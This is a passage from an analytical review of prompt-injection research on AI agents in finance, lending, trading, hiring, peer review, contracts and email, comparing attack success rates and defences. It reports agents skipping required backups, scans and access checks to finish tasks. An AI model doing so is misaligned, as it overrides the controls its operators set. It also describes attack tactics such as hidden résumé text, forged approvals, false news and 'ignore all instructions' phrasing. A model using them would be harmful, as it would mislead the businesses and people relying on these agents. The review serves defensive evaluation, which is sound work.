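*FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing measurements for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The tests covered 107 FinVault attacks and the 107 harmless requests, with one run per case.

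The researchers' own defence, FinHarness, uses fixed rules to score the risk of the user's request and each proposed tool call. A cheap judge model normally reviews the next call, but a stronger one takes over if the scores from the last five steps add up to more than 1. FinHarness can block the call or warn the agent, which can then refuse, change its plan or pass the case to a person.

Adding the scores helps with attacks in which each step looks only slightly suspicious. In one example, an attacker seeks approval for a fake invoice of 20 million yuan, and every step scores 0.22. The total is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after five, which is high enough to bring in the stronger judge. A weaker judge that looked at each step separately approved the request.

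| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond FinVault's compliance prompt | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Extra safety rules in the prompt | 28.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o checks every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| LlamaFirewall, alarms as warnings | 40.2% | 50.5% |
| LlamaFirewall, alarms block the agent | 5.6% | 26.2% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| InferAct, adapted | 0.9% | 8.4% |
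| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, stronger judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |

GuardAgent and InferAct, which check an agent's actions before they take effect, almost eliminated successful attacks. But with these checks in place, the agent approved only nine of the 107 harmless requests. The adapted GuardAgent often blocked a step because the agent hadn't yet checked the customer's identity or documents, even when the agent was still gathering that evidence.

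FinHarness kept approvals of harmless requests close to the unprotected level, but the unprotected agent approved only 44 of 107. A bank's agent with this defence would therefore still fail most legitimate customers. FinHarness allowed 16 successful attacks, compared with 19 when GPT-4o checked every step, a difference that could be due to chance. Its clearer advantage is that it calls the stronger judge less often. The standard version made 138 such calls, compared with 646 for the version that used the stronger judge throughout.

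LlamaFirewall includes PromptGuard 2, the classifier that missed every persuasive attack in the medical tests. PromptGuard 2 flagged none of the 311 steps it scanned during attacks, because they lacked the typical wording of injections. The strict LlamaFirewall result was recalculated from the logs of the warning-only run, so it is less certain than a result from a separate run would be.

The timing of a check matters too. When GPT-4o reviewed each step after the agent had carried it out, too late to stop a transfer, the attack success rate was 38.3%, the same as with no defence. Reviewing each step beforehand cut the rate to 17.8%.

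Jia and colleagues also ran FinHarness on all 856 attacks, and 20.1% succeeded, compared with 24.1% when a cheap judge checked each step. However, six of 24 blunt injections succeeded, up from two. In one of these, the stronger judge accepted the attacker's cover story about correcting an audit record. All the attacks were static, and the team makes no claim about attackers who know how the defence works.

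### Loan applications

In FinVault the user is the attacker, but a lender also has to read documents supplied by applicants. Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) tested this in *PIBench* for Taktile, a company that has a product to sell, and the defence they tested is Taktile's own. It puts delimiter tags around everything the agent didn't write, including application data, uploaded files and tool results, and tells the model to treat the tagged text as data.

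The test has 53 attacks and 25 harmless applications. The agent passes an attacked case if it produces a risk assessment, rates the applicant as high-risk, doesn't approve the loan and doesn't leak personal data. Across 16 models, the average failure rate was 6.8% without tags and 2.3% with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved most, from 27.3% to 8.2%. Five models passed every attacked case without tags, but one of these, GPT-5 Mini, failed 1.8% of cases with tags. Most of the remaining failures across the models involved believable text in uploaded documents.

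The applicants may make the test too easy. One applicant has a credit score of 520, two bankruptcies, no collateral and debts that take up 85% of income, so a model would have to ignore a lot of evidence to approve the loan. An attack on a borderline application would probably succeed more often.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that a model's provider predicts its resistance to attack better than its size or age does, and that OpenAI's models are the most resistant. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack in PIBench without tags, but 27.1% of the FinVault attacks on it succeeded, about four times the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5. PIBench mainly tests whether a model ignores planted text about a bad applicant, while FinVault tests whether it enforces business rules when a user pushes against them. A defence's results can also vary between benchmarks. *The Same Zero* (2026) found that a defence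 that had stopped every attack in its authors' tests let 1.9% through on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

PIBench counts a harmless application as handled correctly if the agent produces a normal assessment without refusing or raising a false alarm, but it doesn't measure whether the assessment is right. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested mortgage agents without any attacks. The best commercial model reached an F1 score of 80.8%, where 100% would mean no false positives and no missed cases. The study also found systematic biases connected with non-English names. A lending agent can therefore make costly or unfair decisions even when a defence stops every attack.

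### Investment agents

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant that reads financial news, shows a customer's portfolio and trades shares. It made two versions with different software frameworks and demonstrated nine attacks on them. The company sells products for protecting AI agents, and the group's article promotes them. In one attack, a malicious web page caused the assistant to leak the customer's conversation. In another, a user obtained someone else's data by changing an identifier, because a tool didn't check who was asking. For that attack, the group recommends testing the tool for vulnerabilities rather than changing the prompt or filtering text. The demonstrations show which attacks are possible, but not how often they would work.

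An attacker can also influence trades by supplying false information. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested a trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini with 15 US stocks. The attacker could only post text in public places that the agent's news feed might include. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's decision to buy, sell or hold, or the number of shares. In 150 repeated runs without an attack, the decision never changed, so random variation is unlikely to explain the results.

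False market information changed 61.7% of the agent's decisions, whereas injected commands changed only 13.8%, or 16.2% if attacks on tools are excluded because this agent had no tools. Two invented reports of company scandals succeeded every time on all 15 stocks. The agent responded to surface signs of credibility, such as a named source. Removing these signs without changing the claim cut the success rate of some attacks from 100% to zero.

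The success criterion affects these rates. If an attack succeeds whenever it changes the agent's decision, its success rate depends partly on what the agent would have done anyway. An invented set of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but 12% when it was about to buy. Many of the false signals were favourable, which gave an agent that already planned to buy no reason to change its decision. In a separate set of attacks based on market events, 87% of the changed decisions matched the action the attacker wanted.

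Stronger models helped only partly. GPT-4o resisted some kinds of false information completely, but invented facts still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5 did no better. Debate among several agents left the attack success rate (ASR) at 74%. This resembles the medical finding that agents reading the same poisoned record don't correct one another. Arranging the agents in a hierarchy cut ASR to 9%. The agents still passed the false story to one another, but the agent responsible for placing trades usually didn't act on it.

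Wang and Saxena recommend that tests of defences give the attack success rate at a fixed false positive rate. They also argue that a detector can't tell a false news report from a true one by its wording alone, so a defence has to check the report's source or compare the report with the state of the market. Their earlier review of 15 academic trading systems found none that both verified the source of a news item and checked it against other outlets.

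### The unequal cost of errors

Attack success rate (ASR) counts every successful attack equally, so a leaked account balance counts as much as a payment to a sanctioned company, as *FinVault* acknowledges. *SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents in commerce, notes that an injection in finance can trigger an irreversible transaction. In Wang and Saxena's test, each attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. This figure is the amount put at risk, not the loss, but many agents reading the same false report could make the same trade at once.

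Roelofs and colleagues estimate what injections could cost a lender that handles 50,000 applications a year, with an average loan of $250,000. If injections caused the lender to wrongly approve 1% of applications, it would make 500 bad loans worth $125 million. They assume that 15% to 35% of these borrowers would default and that the lender would lose 40% to 45% of each defaulted loan. The expected loss is then about $8 million to $20 million a year, or $15,000 to $39,000 per bad loan.

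The assumption that injections would change 1% of decisions is high. To reach 1%, attackers would have to tamper with about 15% of all applications at the average failure rate without tags, or about 4% with the weakest model.

A defence also has a cost when it turns away good customers. Let a be the share of applications that contain an attack, r the reduction in ASR, L the loss from a bad loan, f the share of harmless applications that the defence wrongly rejects, and g the profit lost on each one. If every harmless applicant deserves a loan, the defence saves money when

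a × r × L > (1 − a) × f × g.

Suppose that 1% of applications contain an attack, a bad loan costs $25,000 and a lost customer costs $5,000. With PIBench's average improvement of 4.5 percentage points, the defence saves an average of $11.25 per application, so it is worth using only if it wrongly rejects fewer than about 0.23% of harmless applications. Taktile found no false alarms in 400 runs. Even if all 400 runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. The runs used only 25 different applications, so the uncertainty is much greater.

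An agent can hold a suspicious payment until a person checks it, so a false alarm can cause a delay instead of a lost customer, while a missed attack may cost the whole amount. FinHarness lets the agent pass cases to a person, but harmless requests waiting for review presumably lower its reported approval rate as much as refusals do.

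## What have tests in document processing found?

A document-processing agent acts on files from people who may gain from its conclusions, such as job applicants, suppliers or researchers submitting papers for review. These people can hide text in a file so that the model reads it but a person never sees it.

### Text that only the model reads

An attacker can hide text by using white or very small type, or by putting it in a file's metadata, in a covered layer of a PDF or in characters with no visible width. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used an altered font in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, so that readers saw a harmless notice but software extracted an instruction from the same passage.

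Giving the model an image of the page would close most of this gap, because the model would see roughly what a person sees, but it wouldn't stop an attack that uses visible text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested a defence that turns text into an image before the model reads it. On one task, human attackers targeted four models with an instruction inside what looked like an ordinary bill. The attack succeeded against all four models when they read text and against three when they read an image.

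### Résumés

In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025), who work at the job site Indeed, report finding résumés on the site with hidden instructions to rate the applicant highly. All the examples they identified used very small white type. They don't estimate how common such résumés are.

They then tested five OpenAI models on comparing a résumé with each of an employer's criteria and giving each criterion a label from 0 (no evidence) to 4. They tried ten injections on each model in 24 set-ups (12 prompt layouts, each with two output formats), which made 1,200 experiments. Each experiment ran the same 50 applicant-job pairs, covering 485 criteria, with and without the injected text. An attack succeeded if the share of zeros fell by a statistically significant amount, which happened in 317 experiments (26.4%).

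The layouts differ in where the résumé goes and what the prompt says about it. These results cover the layouts that passed the résumé to the model as tool output, and combine both output formats.

| Protection in the prompt | Successful attacks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Tags around the résumé | 39 |
| Tags and a warning about tool outputs | 32 |
| Tags and a warning about tool outputs and tagged text | 22 |
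| Tags and a statement that the applicant is attempting an attack | 17 |
| The same, with the statement right before and after the résumé | 12 |

Tags gave little protection without an explanation of what they meant. The best layout used the protection in the last row but put the résumé in the user's message. Only four attacks in 100 succeeded against it, all on GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family.

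One of the two output formats also required the model to report whether the résumé contained an attack. Across all layouts, attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time with this format and 30.3% with the other.

The choice of model mattered even more. Averaged over all the set-ups, injections succeeded 0.8% of the time against o4-mini and 52.1% against GPT-4.1-mini. Akdemir and Levy point out that the best layout cut GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 52.1% to zero. But most of the set-ups in that average include some protection, so 52.1% isn't an unprotected baseline. In GPT-4.1-mini's worst set-up, all ten injections succeeded. The zero is also the best result among 24 set-ups tested on the same ten injections, so a new injection might still succeed.

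These rates are shares of experiments, not of applicants. If about a third of the labels start at zero, a fall of less than about five percentage points in that share would not be significant with 485 criteria, even before Akdemir and Levy's correction for running many tests. An attack that helped a few applicants could therefore count as a failure. However, the test injections may be stronger than the ones in circulation. Most of the real examples contain a plain order to disregard instructions, which succeeded 16.7% of the time in the tests, compared with 46.7% for a false claim that the chief executive had already approved the candidate.

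The best layout includes a warning that every applicant is cheating, which is untrue of most of them. Akdemir and Levy saw no drawback except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer, but they haven't yet measured the effect on overall label quality. The warning might well make the model judge honest applicants more harshly. This matters to Indeed, which would rather neutralise an injection than reject the applicant, since a third-party résumé tool may have added the text without the applicant's permission.

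### Papers under peer review

*Publish to Perish* (2025) recounts that in June 2025 readers found preprints with hidden prompts for any LLM that might review them. The paper's small test of such prompts on GPT-4o couldn't show that they worked because of a ceiling effect: the model already rated the papers highly without them, which left little room for the scores to rise.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10 without an attack. They gave 12 models 898 machine-learning papers, with and without one hidden instruction. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76.0% of the low-rated papers and gave 70.9% of them a score of 8 or higher. GPT-5.4 raised its score for 9.5% and gave 1.8% a score of 8 or higher.

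These figures still depend on how strictly each model scores papers without an attack. GPT-5.4-mini never raised a low-rated paper to 8, but it rated at least 99% of papers below 8 even without an attack, so the result may reflect strict scoring rather than resistance to the attack. Under attack, its scores rose for 8% to 22% of the papers, depending on the conference.

Li and colleagues tested no defences. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewing model to resist injected text. One model learns to write text that raises the reviewer's scores, and the reviewer then learns to give an attacked paper the same review as the clean version. The two steps repeat, so each model trains against a stronger opponent. The team tested the trained reviewer on 1,286 conference papers and compared its decisions with the real ones.

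| Reviewer | Injected text | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | No | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| SafeReview | No | 29.5% | 36.7% |
| No defence | Yes | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| One round of training | Yes | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| SafeReview | Yes | 38.2% | 33.7% |

The attack makes the undefended reviewer more lenient with all papers, so it accepts more weak ones and rejects fewer good ones. SafeReview roughly halves the increase in weak papers accepted, from 18.2 to 8.7 percentage points, but most of the benefit comes from the first round of training. A larger attacking model was more successful, and SafeReview accepted 45.3% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The reviewer is also unreliable without an attack, since even after training it would reject more than a third of the papers that the conference accepted.

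Xin and colleagues also tried rejecting any paper in which PromptGuard 2 flagged a section. This let through only 10.6% of the weak papers but also rejected 88.1% of the good ones, which they call severe over-blocking. However, the comparison used attacked papers, and the good ones seem to have carried injected text too. Many of the rejections may therefore have been correct detections, so the 88.1% shouldn't be read as a false positive rate.

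### Contracts and industrial documents

Tests on contracts show more clearly how often detectors raise false alarms. Contracts consist largely of statements about what somebody must do, which a detector could easily mistake for instructions. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven off-the-shelf detectors on English-language US commercial contracts and judged none of them fit for use. Version 1 of a detector from ProtectAI flagged 0.59% of clean contracts, while version 2 flagged 60.61%, so a company that updated its detector could find most of its contracts blocked. The paper's own LLM-based detector showed that the injections can be detected, but the tests didn't include text that is in a file but hidden when the file is displayed.

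*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers industrial paperwork, including procurement, customs classification and quality control. Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate differed more by type of attack than by type of document, ranging only from 59.0% for customs to 70.4% for quality control and standard product records. Attacks that falsified information succeeded most often in every task, with rates from 74% for procurement to 97% for predictive maintenance.

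### An email assistant

Email also contains many legitimate requests, and an attacker can get text to an assistant just by sending a message. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. The user asked for a summary of recent emails or for information on a topic. To succeed, the attacker's email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant send an email with the required address and content.

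The first phase had four scenarios, two models and five defences, giving 40 combinations. The defences were spotlighting, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft, a judge model, TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activations for signs that outside text has changed its task, and all four together. Participants knew how the defences worked and got feedback on each attempt, so they could revise their emails.

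Fewer than 1% of attempts in this phase succeeded, but that figure includes the failed attempts people made before finding something that worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that eventually beat each combination they attempted. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini in the most complex scenario, where the assistant had to find a profit forecast in another email and send it to the attacker.

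| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Judge model | 31.8% |
| All together | 16.6% |

Across the four scenarios, successful teams also needed more attempts before their first success against the judge model, averaging 506, compared with 159 against TaskTracker and 89 against the classifier.

Every combination included a defence, so the contest had no unprotected baseline. The logs partly make up for this because they record what the assistant did even when a detector had flagged the email. About 24,400 attempts in the first phase produced exactly the call the attacker wanted, and the detectors had flagged about 21,400 of them (88%). The emails that were best at controlling the model were also easier to detect. The assistant called the email tool for about 19% of flagged emails and 4% of unflagged ones.

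The contest gives less information about how much these defences interfere with normal use. Abdelnabi and colleagues set the detectors to raise few false alarms on invented emails, and they scored the attack but not the summary the user had asked for. They suspect spotlighting protected one model, Phi-3, partly by making the longer inputs too hard for it to process.

After the contest, the team replayed the collected attacks on other models. The attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 32.0% on Meta SecAlign and 22.8% on GPT-5. Attacks on Meta SecAlign had succeeded less than 5% of the time on AgentDojo, so that low rate depended a good deal on the kind of attacks AgentDojo uses. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new attacks based on the successful ones and did not revise any that failed. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2.

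### Answers from retrieved documents

Stacking defences helped most in the email contest. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) measured what each layer of defence added in systems that answer from retrieved documents. It ran 847 attacks on seven models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The first layer compares each retrieved passage with known harmless passages and known attacks, and looks for suspicious phrases. The second puts delimiters around each document and tells the model to treat the contents as reference material. The third checks the answer for signs that the model followed an instruction in a document. If it finds any, it removes the affected part or rejects the answer.

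| Layers | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless passages flagged | Task performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Passage filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and prompt structure | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, prompt structure and answer check | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The filter stopped 44% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the new prompt structure stopped 43% of the rest, and the answer check stopped 63% of what remained. These shares depend on the order in which the team added the layers. The second and third layers might stop a larger or smaller share on their own, but none of the four main set-ups uses either one alone.

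Ramakrishnan and Balaji started with 200 attack templates, generated 647 variations automatically and had experts validate the cases. They don't identify the experts or explain who or what decided whether an attack had succeeded. They also don't say whether the filter's list of known attacks was separate from the test cases. If the two overlapped, the filter was being tested on attacks already on its list. Even if no attack appeared in both, variations on the same template could have.

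The 94.3% is also a weak guide to document work because it comes largely from MMLU and HellaSwag, general tests of knowledge and common sense that don't require the model to find an answer in a retrieved file. A filter that deletes a needed clause from a contract would hardly affect those scores. The false alarm rate is more relevant. The full system still flagged 5.7% of harmless passages, often because they contained instruction-like language, as technical manuals do. That rate fell as Ramakrishnan and Balaji added layers, which is odd because extra checks usually add false alarms. They say the answer check can correct an overcautious filter, but this doesn't explain why the rate fell when they changed only the prompt.

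### Finishing the job without the safeguard

An attacker may be able to make an agent skip a security check without planting any text. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied agents that edit files, upload them and query databases under rules that require a safeguard first, such as a backup, a scan for sensitive information or an access check. In their threat model, the attacker makes the safeguard's service fail for a while, for example by using up a shared quota. The agent then looks for another way to finish the job and may upload a file without scanning it.

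Seven models attempted 12 tasks and were scored on the actual file contents, uploads and queries. Agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) when faults targeted the safeguard's service, compared with 9 of 247 (3.6%) when faults occurred in random places. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test that measured only task completion would have counted those 39 as successes.

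Agents skipped the safeguard in 84 of 251 runs without a fault (33.5%), so much of the problem does not depend on an attacker. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but only because it tended to ignore safeguards from the start. It completed none of its tasks with the safeguard in place when the service was under attack.

The team's defence, ARGUS, lists the conditions that each operation must meet and checks them just before the operation takes effect, whatever route the agent takes. A separate experiment of 864 runs compared no defence, a version that only blocks unsafe operations, and a version that also tells the agent how to meet the missing condition. Agents without a defence lost protection 97 times, and those with either version never did. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly built check should prevent every such loss, so the amount of work the agents still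 finished is more informative.

When the safeguard's service failed, Qwen Plus with no defence completed 30 of 36 tasks, but only seven of them safely. Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished, and GPT-4o mini completed just 9 of 35. Adding guidance raised GPT-4o mini's result to 21 of 33 and DeepSeek Flash's from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus improved less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve because it already completed nearly every task under blocking.

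Permission can also lapse between the check and the operation. One test added simulated payments and used scripted steps, with no model choosing them. The original ARGUS rejected none of 112 operations whose authorisation had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm. It rejected all 112 after the team made it recheck authorisation immediately before each operation.

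## Do results carry over from one sector to another?

Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded about 7% of the time in a test on loan applications and 66% of the time in a medical test. The two tests also differ in nearly every other respect, so these rates don't show that medical agents are nine times as vulnerable.

### Why the published rates can't be ranked

The table compares five of the tests from the three sectors.

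| Test | Where the hostile text arrives | What counts as a success | Divided by | Rate without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinVault (finance) | User's request | Agent breaks the targeted rule | All attacks | 6.7% to 50.0% across ten models |
| PIBench (loans) | Application data and files | Agent fails to rate the applicant as high-risk, approves the loan or leaks data | All attacked cases | 6.8%, average of 16 models |
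| MPIB, indirect attacks (medicine) | Retrieved document | Judge model finds moderate harm or worse, or gives no usable rating | All attacked cases | 66.3%, average of 13 models |
| Sakib and colleagues (medicine) | Patient record | Correct answer changes to the attacker's option | Cases correct without an attack | 60.9%, MDAgents on Llama-3.3-70B |
| Akdemir and Levy (résumés) | Résumé | Significantly fewer criteria get the label "no evidence" | Experiments, each with 50 applicant-job pairs | 44%, average of five models |

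FinVault's agent has to enforce rules against its own user, whereas most of the medical tests put the attack in the record. A defence that marks outside documents as untrusted might therefore help in the medical tests but not in FinVault.

The rule for counting an attack as successful can change the success rate more than any plausible difference between sectors. Counting only severe harm more than halves MPIB's rate for indirect attacks, and counting weaknesses instead of attacks raises every model's rate in FinVault. Comparing how much defences reduce the rates doesn't solve the problem, because the reduction depends partly on the starting rate. PIBench's tags removed about two thirds of the failures, but the rate fell by only 4.5 percentage points because it was already low.

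To compare sectors, a tester has to keep the agent, the attack method, the scoring and the defences the same and change only the documents.

### One test on three kinds of document

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) comes closest to testing whether results carry over between sectors. It has 15 tasks each on invented financial, legal and general documents. The financial tasks ask for share recommendations, risk ratings and the direction of policy. The legal tasks cover contract review and compliance, and the general tasks cover factual questions, summaries and the tone of a text.

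Pai used two attacks. One orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In the other, a persuasive injection, a model reads the document and writes a passage that supports the attacker's conclusion in the same professional vocabulary. In one example, the passage reads like an analyst's comment and plays down a fund's risk. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rates the fund as low-risk, although the document describes the risk as medium to high.

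Each main condition has 90 trials per model and attack, from two runs of the 45 tasks with different injected texts. Llama Guard 4 has 45, for a total of 3,510 trials. These are the success rates for the persuasive injections.

| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Spotlighting (markers only) | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
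| Spotlighting and sandwiching | 4.4% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Paraphrasing and spotlighting | 3.3% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

Paraphrasing is the only single defence that clearly helped on all three models. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the defence had no effect, and Pai reports 0.039 for Haiku, 0.041 for Llama and 0.0004 for Gemini. The first two are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the test treats two runs of the same task as independent. Across the three models, 16 attacks succeeded with paraphrasing alone and 17 with paraphrasing and spotlighting together, although Pai recommends the combination for the greatest protection.

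Spotlighting cut the number of successful attacks on Haiku from 13 to six and had no effect on the other two models. Pai concludes that a defence's benefit depends heavily on the model. That may be right, but the drop on Haiku could be due to chance (p is about 0.14).

On Gemini, spotlighting cut the success rate of explicit orders from 38.9% to 11.1% but barely changed the rate for persuasive injections. A result for one kind of attack may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same model, documents and defence.

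Pai also reports over-refusal of 90% or more for Llama Guard 4 and none for paraphrasing, measured as a share of failed tasks rather than all tasks. With Llama Guard 4, Haiku refused 18 of 90 tasks (20%), and on Gemini refusals made up only 62.5% of failures, which is below the reported range. Every document contained an attack, so some refusals were presumably correct detections, and the study can't show how often any of these defences would disrupt work on a harmless document. Under attack, paraphrasing raised task completion on all three models, most of all on Llama, from 75.0% to 87.2%.

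### Are financial documents harder to protect?

Pai concludes that financial documents carry the highest risk and are hard to defend. The next table gives the number of successful persuasive injections without a defence and with paraphrasing as the defence. Each model had 30 trials per kind of document.

| Documents | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | All three (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
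| Financial | 8 → 2 | 10 → 4 | 9 → 1 | 27 → 7 |
| Legal | 4 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 7 → 2 | 13 → 4 |
| General | 1 → 1 | 8 → 4 | 3 → 0 | 12 → 5 |

There is some evidence that financial documents are at higher risk. They had the highest unprotected rate on every model (26.7% to 33.3%), and their combined rate is about twice that of the other two groups. But all 90 financial trials come from 15 tasks, and those tasks differ from the others in more than their subject. An injected opinion can change a judgment, such as a share recommendation, more easily than the answer to a factual question, which may be in the document. The type of question might therefore explain the gap as well as the sector does.

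The claim that financial documents resist defences is weaker. Paraphrasing cut successful attacks by 74% on financial documents, 69% on legal ones and 58% on general ones. More attacks still succeeded on financial documents because more had succeeded before paraphrasing. Pai describes the success rates on legal and general documents as near zero on all models after paraphrasing, but on Llama four attacks still succeeded on general documents, the same number as on financial ones.

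The results for a single model are also imprecise. With paraphrasing, successful attacks on Haiku fell from eight in 30 to two, which isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level (two-sided p of about 0.08). The fall on Llama isn't significant either (p of about 0.13), but the fall on Gemini is (p of about 0.01). Since the rate fell on all three models, paraphrasing probably does help on these tasks. But a bank that used Haiku's remaining rate of 6.7% would be relying on two successes in 30, which are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 21%.

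### Why paraphrasing may have helped

The result is surprising because paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning. Pai attributes it to the injections' reliance on an authoritative tone, which rewriting in neutral language removes while leaving the facts. Wang and Saxena's work on a trading agent gives this some support, since removing signs of credibility from a false report made some attacks on the agent fail completely.

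There is another possible explanation. Claude Haiku did all the rewriting, so the agents built on Llama and Gemini got help from a second model that may be better at spotting a suspicious passage. Pai gives three reasons for thinking that this isn't what happened:

- Haiku is smaller than Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet Gemini benefited most.
- A more capable helper should help every agent equally, but the success rate fell more on Haiku than on Llama.
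- The rewritten document contains less than the original, so the rewriting can't be adding knowledge.

None of these points settles the question. Size matters less here than resistance to injection, and Haiku resisted every explicit order in the study, while Gemini followed 38.9% of them. The success rate fell further on Haiku than on Llama only in relative terms (69% compared with 55%); in percentage points it fell less (10.0 compared with 12.2). One would also expect a shorter document if Haiku had treated the injected passage as out of place and dropped it.

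A direct test would have each model rewrite the documents itself, and would check whether the injected claim remained. Pai leaves tests with other rewriting models to future work. The result would affect the choice of defence, because a cheap model should be enough if the change of tone provides the protection, but if Haiku is filtering the text, the protection depends on Haiku's judgment. Claude Haiku also judged whether each attack had succeeded, with a keyword check but no human review.

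### Ten sectors and no breakdown

An older benchmark, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested the same defences on ten agents, including a financial analyst, a legal consultant, a medical adviser and a psychological counsellor. Each agent had five ordinary tasks, and an attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool. The paper reports results by model, attack and defence but not by sector, although its tests could have allowed that comparison.

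Even a breakdown by sector might not have revealed much. Each tool takes no arguments and always returns the same prepared text, so the medical adviser differs from the financial analyst mainly in the names and descriptions of its tools. An attack that changed a diagnosis without calling a tool wouldn't count.

The results show how much a defence's effect can vary between models, and they cover far more cases than Pai had. Averaged over 13 models, delimiters cut the success rate of indirect injections only from 28.0% to 25.0%. But on GPT-3.5 Turbo they cut it from 59.0% to 23.8%, and on GPT-4o-mini the rate rose from 41.5% to 49.5%. All these models are long out of date.

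### Attacks that work on several kinds of agent

In the AgentBeats Security Arena, a contest held in March and April 2026, teams built attacking and defending agents on the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes the contest's 21 scenarios, which include approving expenses, assessing a supplier, ordering stock from an invoice and deciding whether to accept a research paper. The attacker sees each reply and can try again, while the defender starts afresh every time. The main security results don't cover medical records, portfolio advice or résumés, which appear only among ten practice scenarios.

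The organisers' count of shared attack forms comes from *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a blog post the same three people wrote for their employer, Lambda. They sorted 1,433 winning attacks into ten groups by their rhetoric. Four of these groups each won in several scenarios, and together they included 664 of the attacks (46%) and covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. One of the four, an invented prior approval, worked on both an expense-clerk agent and an agent that reorders industrial supplies. The other six groups were each concentrated in a single scenario.

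This is reasonable evidence that some attacks carry over between kinds of work, although the post doesn't explain how the grouping was checked. The paper counts 3,439 wins, so the 1,433 are presumably a filtered set. Two teams' results are also consistent with some attacks carrying over. A team that built specialised attacks for each practice scenario dropped at least 13 places when the scenarios changed, and a team with a general method rose by at least as many.

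Defences that used the same model also had similar weaknesses. Attack success ranged from 5.7% to 32.2% across the teams' defenders, but they did worst in nearly the same scenarios as the organisers' basic defender (rank correlation 0.95).

Those weak spots changed with the model. In the stock-ordering scenario, attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 44 of 50 contests, while none of 45 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three larger models also had different weaknesses from one another. In a follow-up with Opus as the attacker, each model faced 60 contests per scenario.

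| What the attacker wanted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of another user's password | 63.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Acceptance of a rejected paper | 0.0% | 1.7% | 78.3% |
| A forbidden account number in meeting notes | 41.7% | 50.0% | 91.7% |

Opus was the weakest of the three at protecting the password and the strongest at resisting forged review scores. An organisation that chose a model by its overall attack success rate could easily choose the wrong one for its own work. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios because earlier runs had shown large gaps or high rates, so the models generally differ less than they do in the table.

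### One added paragraph in six scenarios

The same team tested a simple defence in six of the scenarios by adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the model to distrust a later addition if it contradicted the main document. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270.

| Scenario | Without the paragraph (of 45) | With it (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a rejected paper | 13 | 0 |
| Giving away goods in a game | 10 | 0 |
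| Passing a risky supplier | 6 | 1 |
| Account number in meeting notes | 30 | 23 |
| Approving vulnerable code | 33 | 28 |
| Disclosing a password | 18 | 18 |

The first two scenarios account for 23 of the 40 attacks prevented, and all 23 were against Gemini. The changes in the other four scenarios are small enough to be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because forged review scores contradict the real ones, while a request meant to coax out a password doesn't contradict anything.

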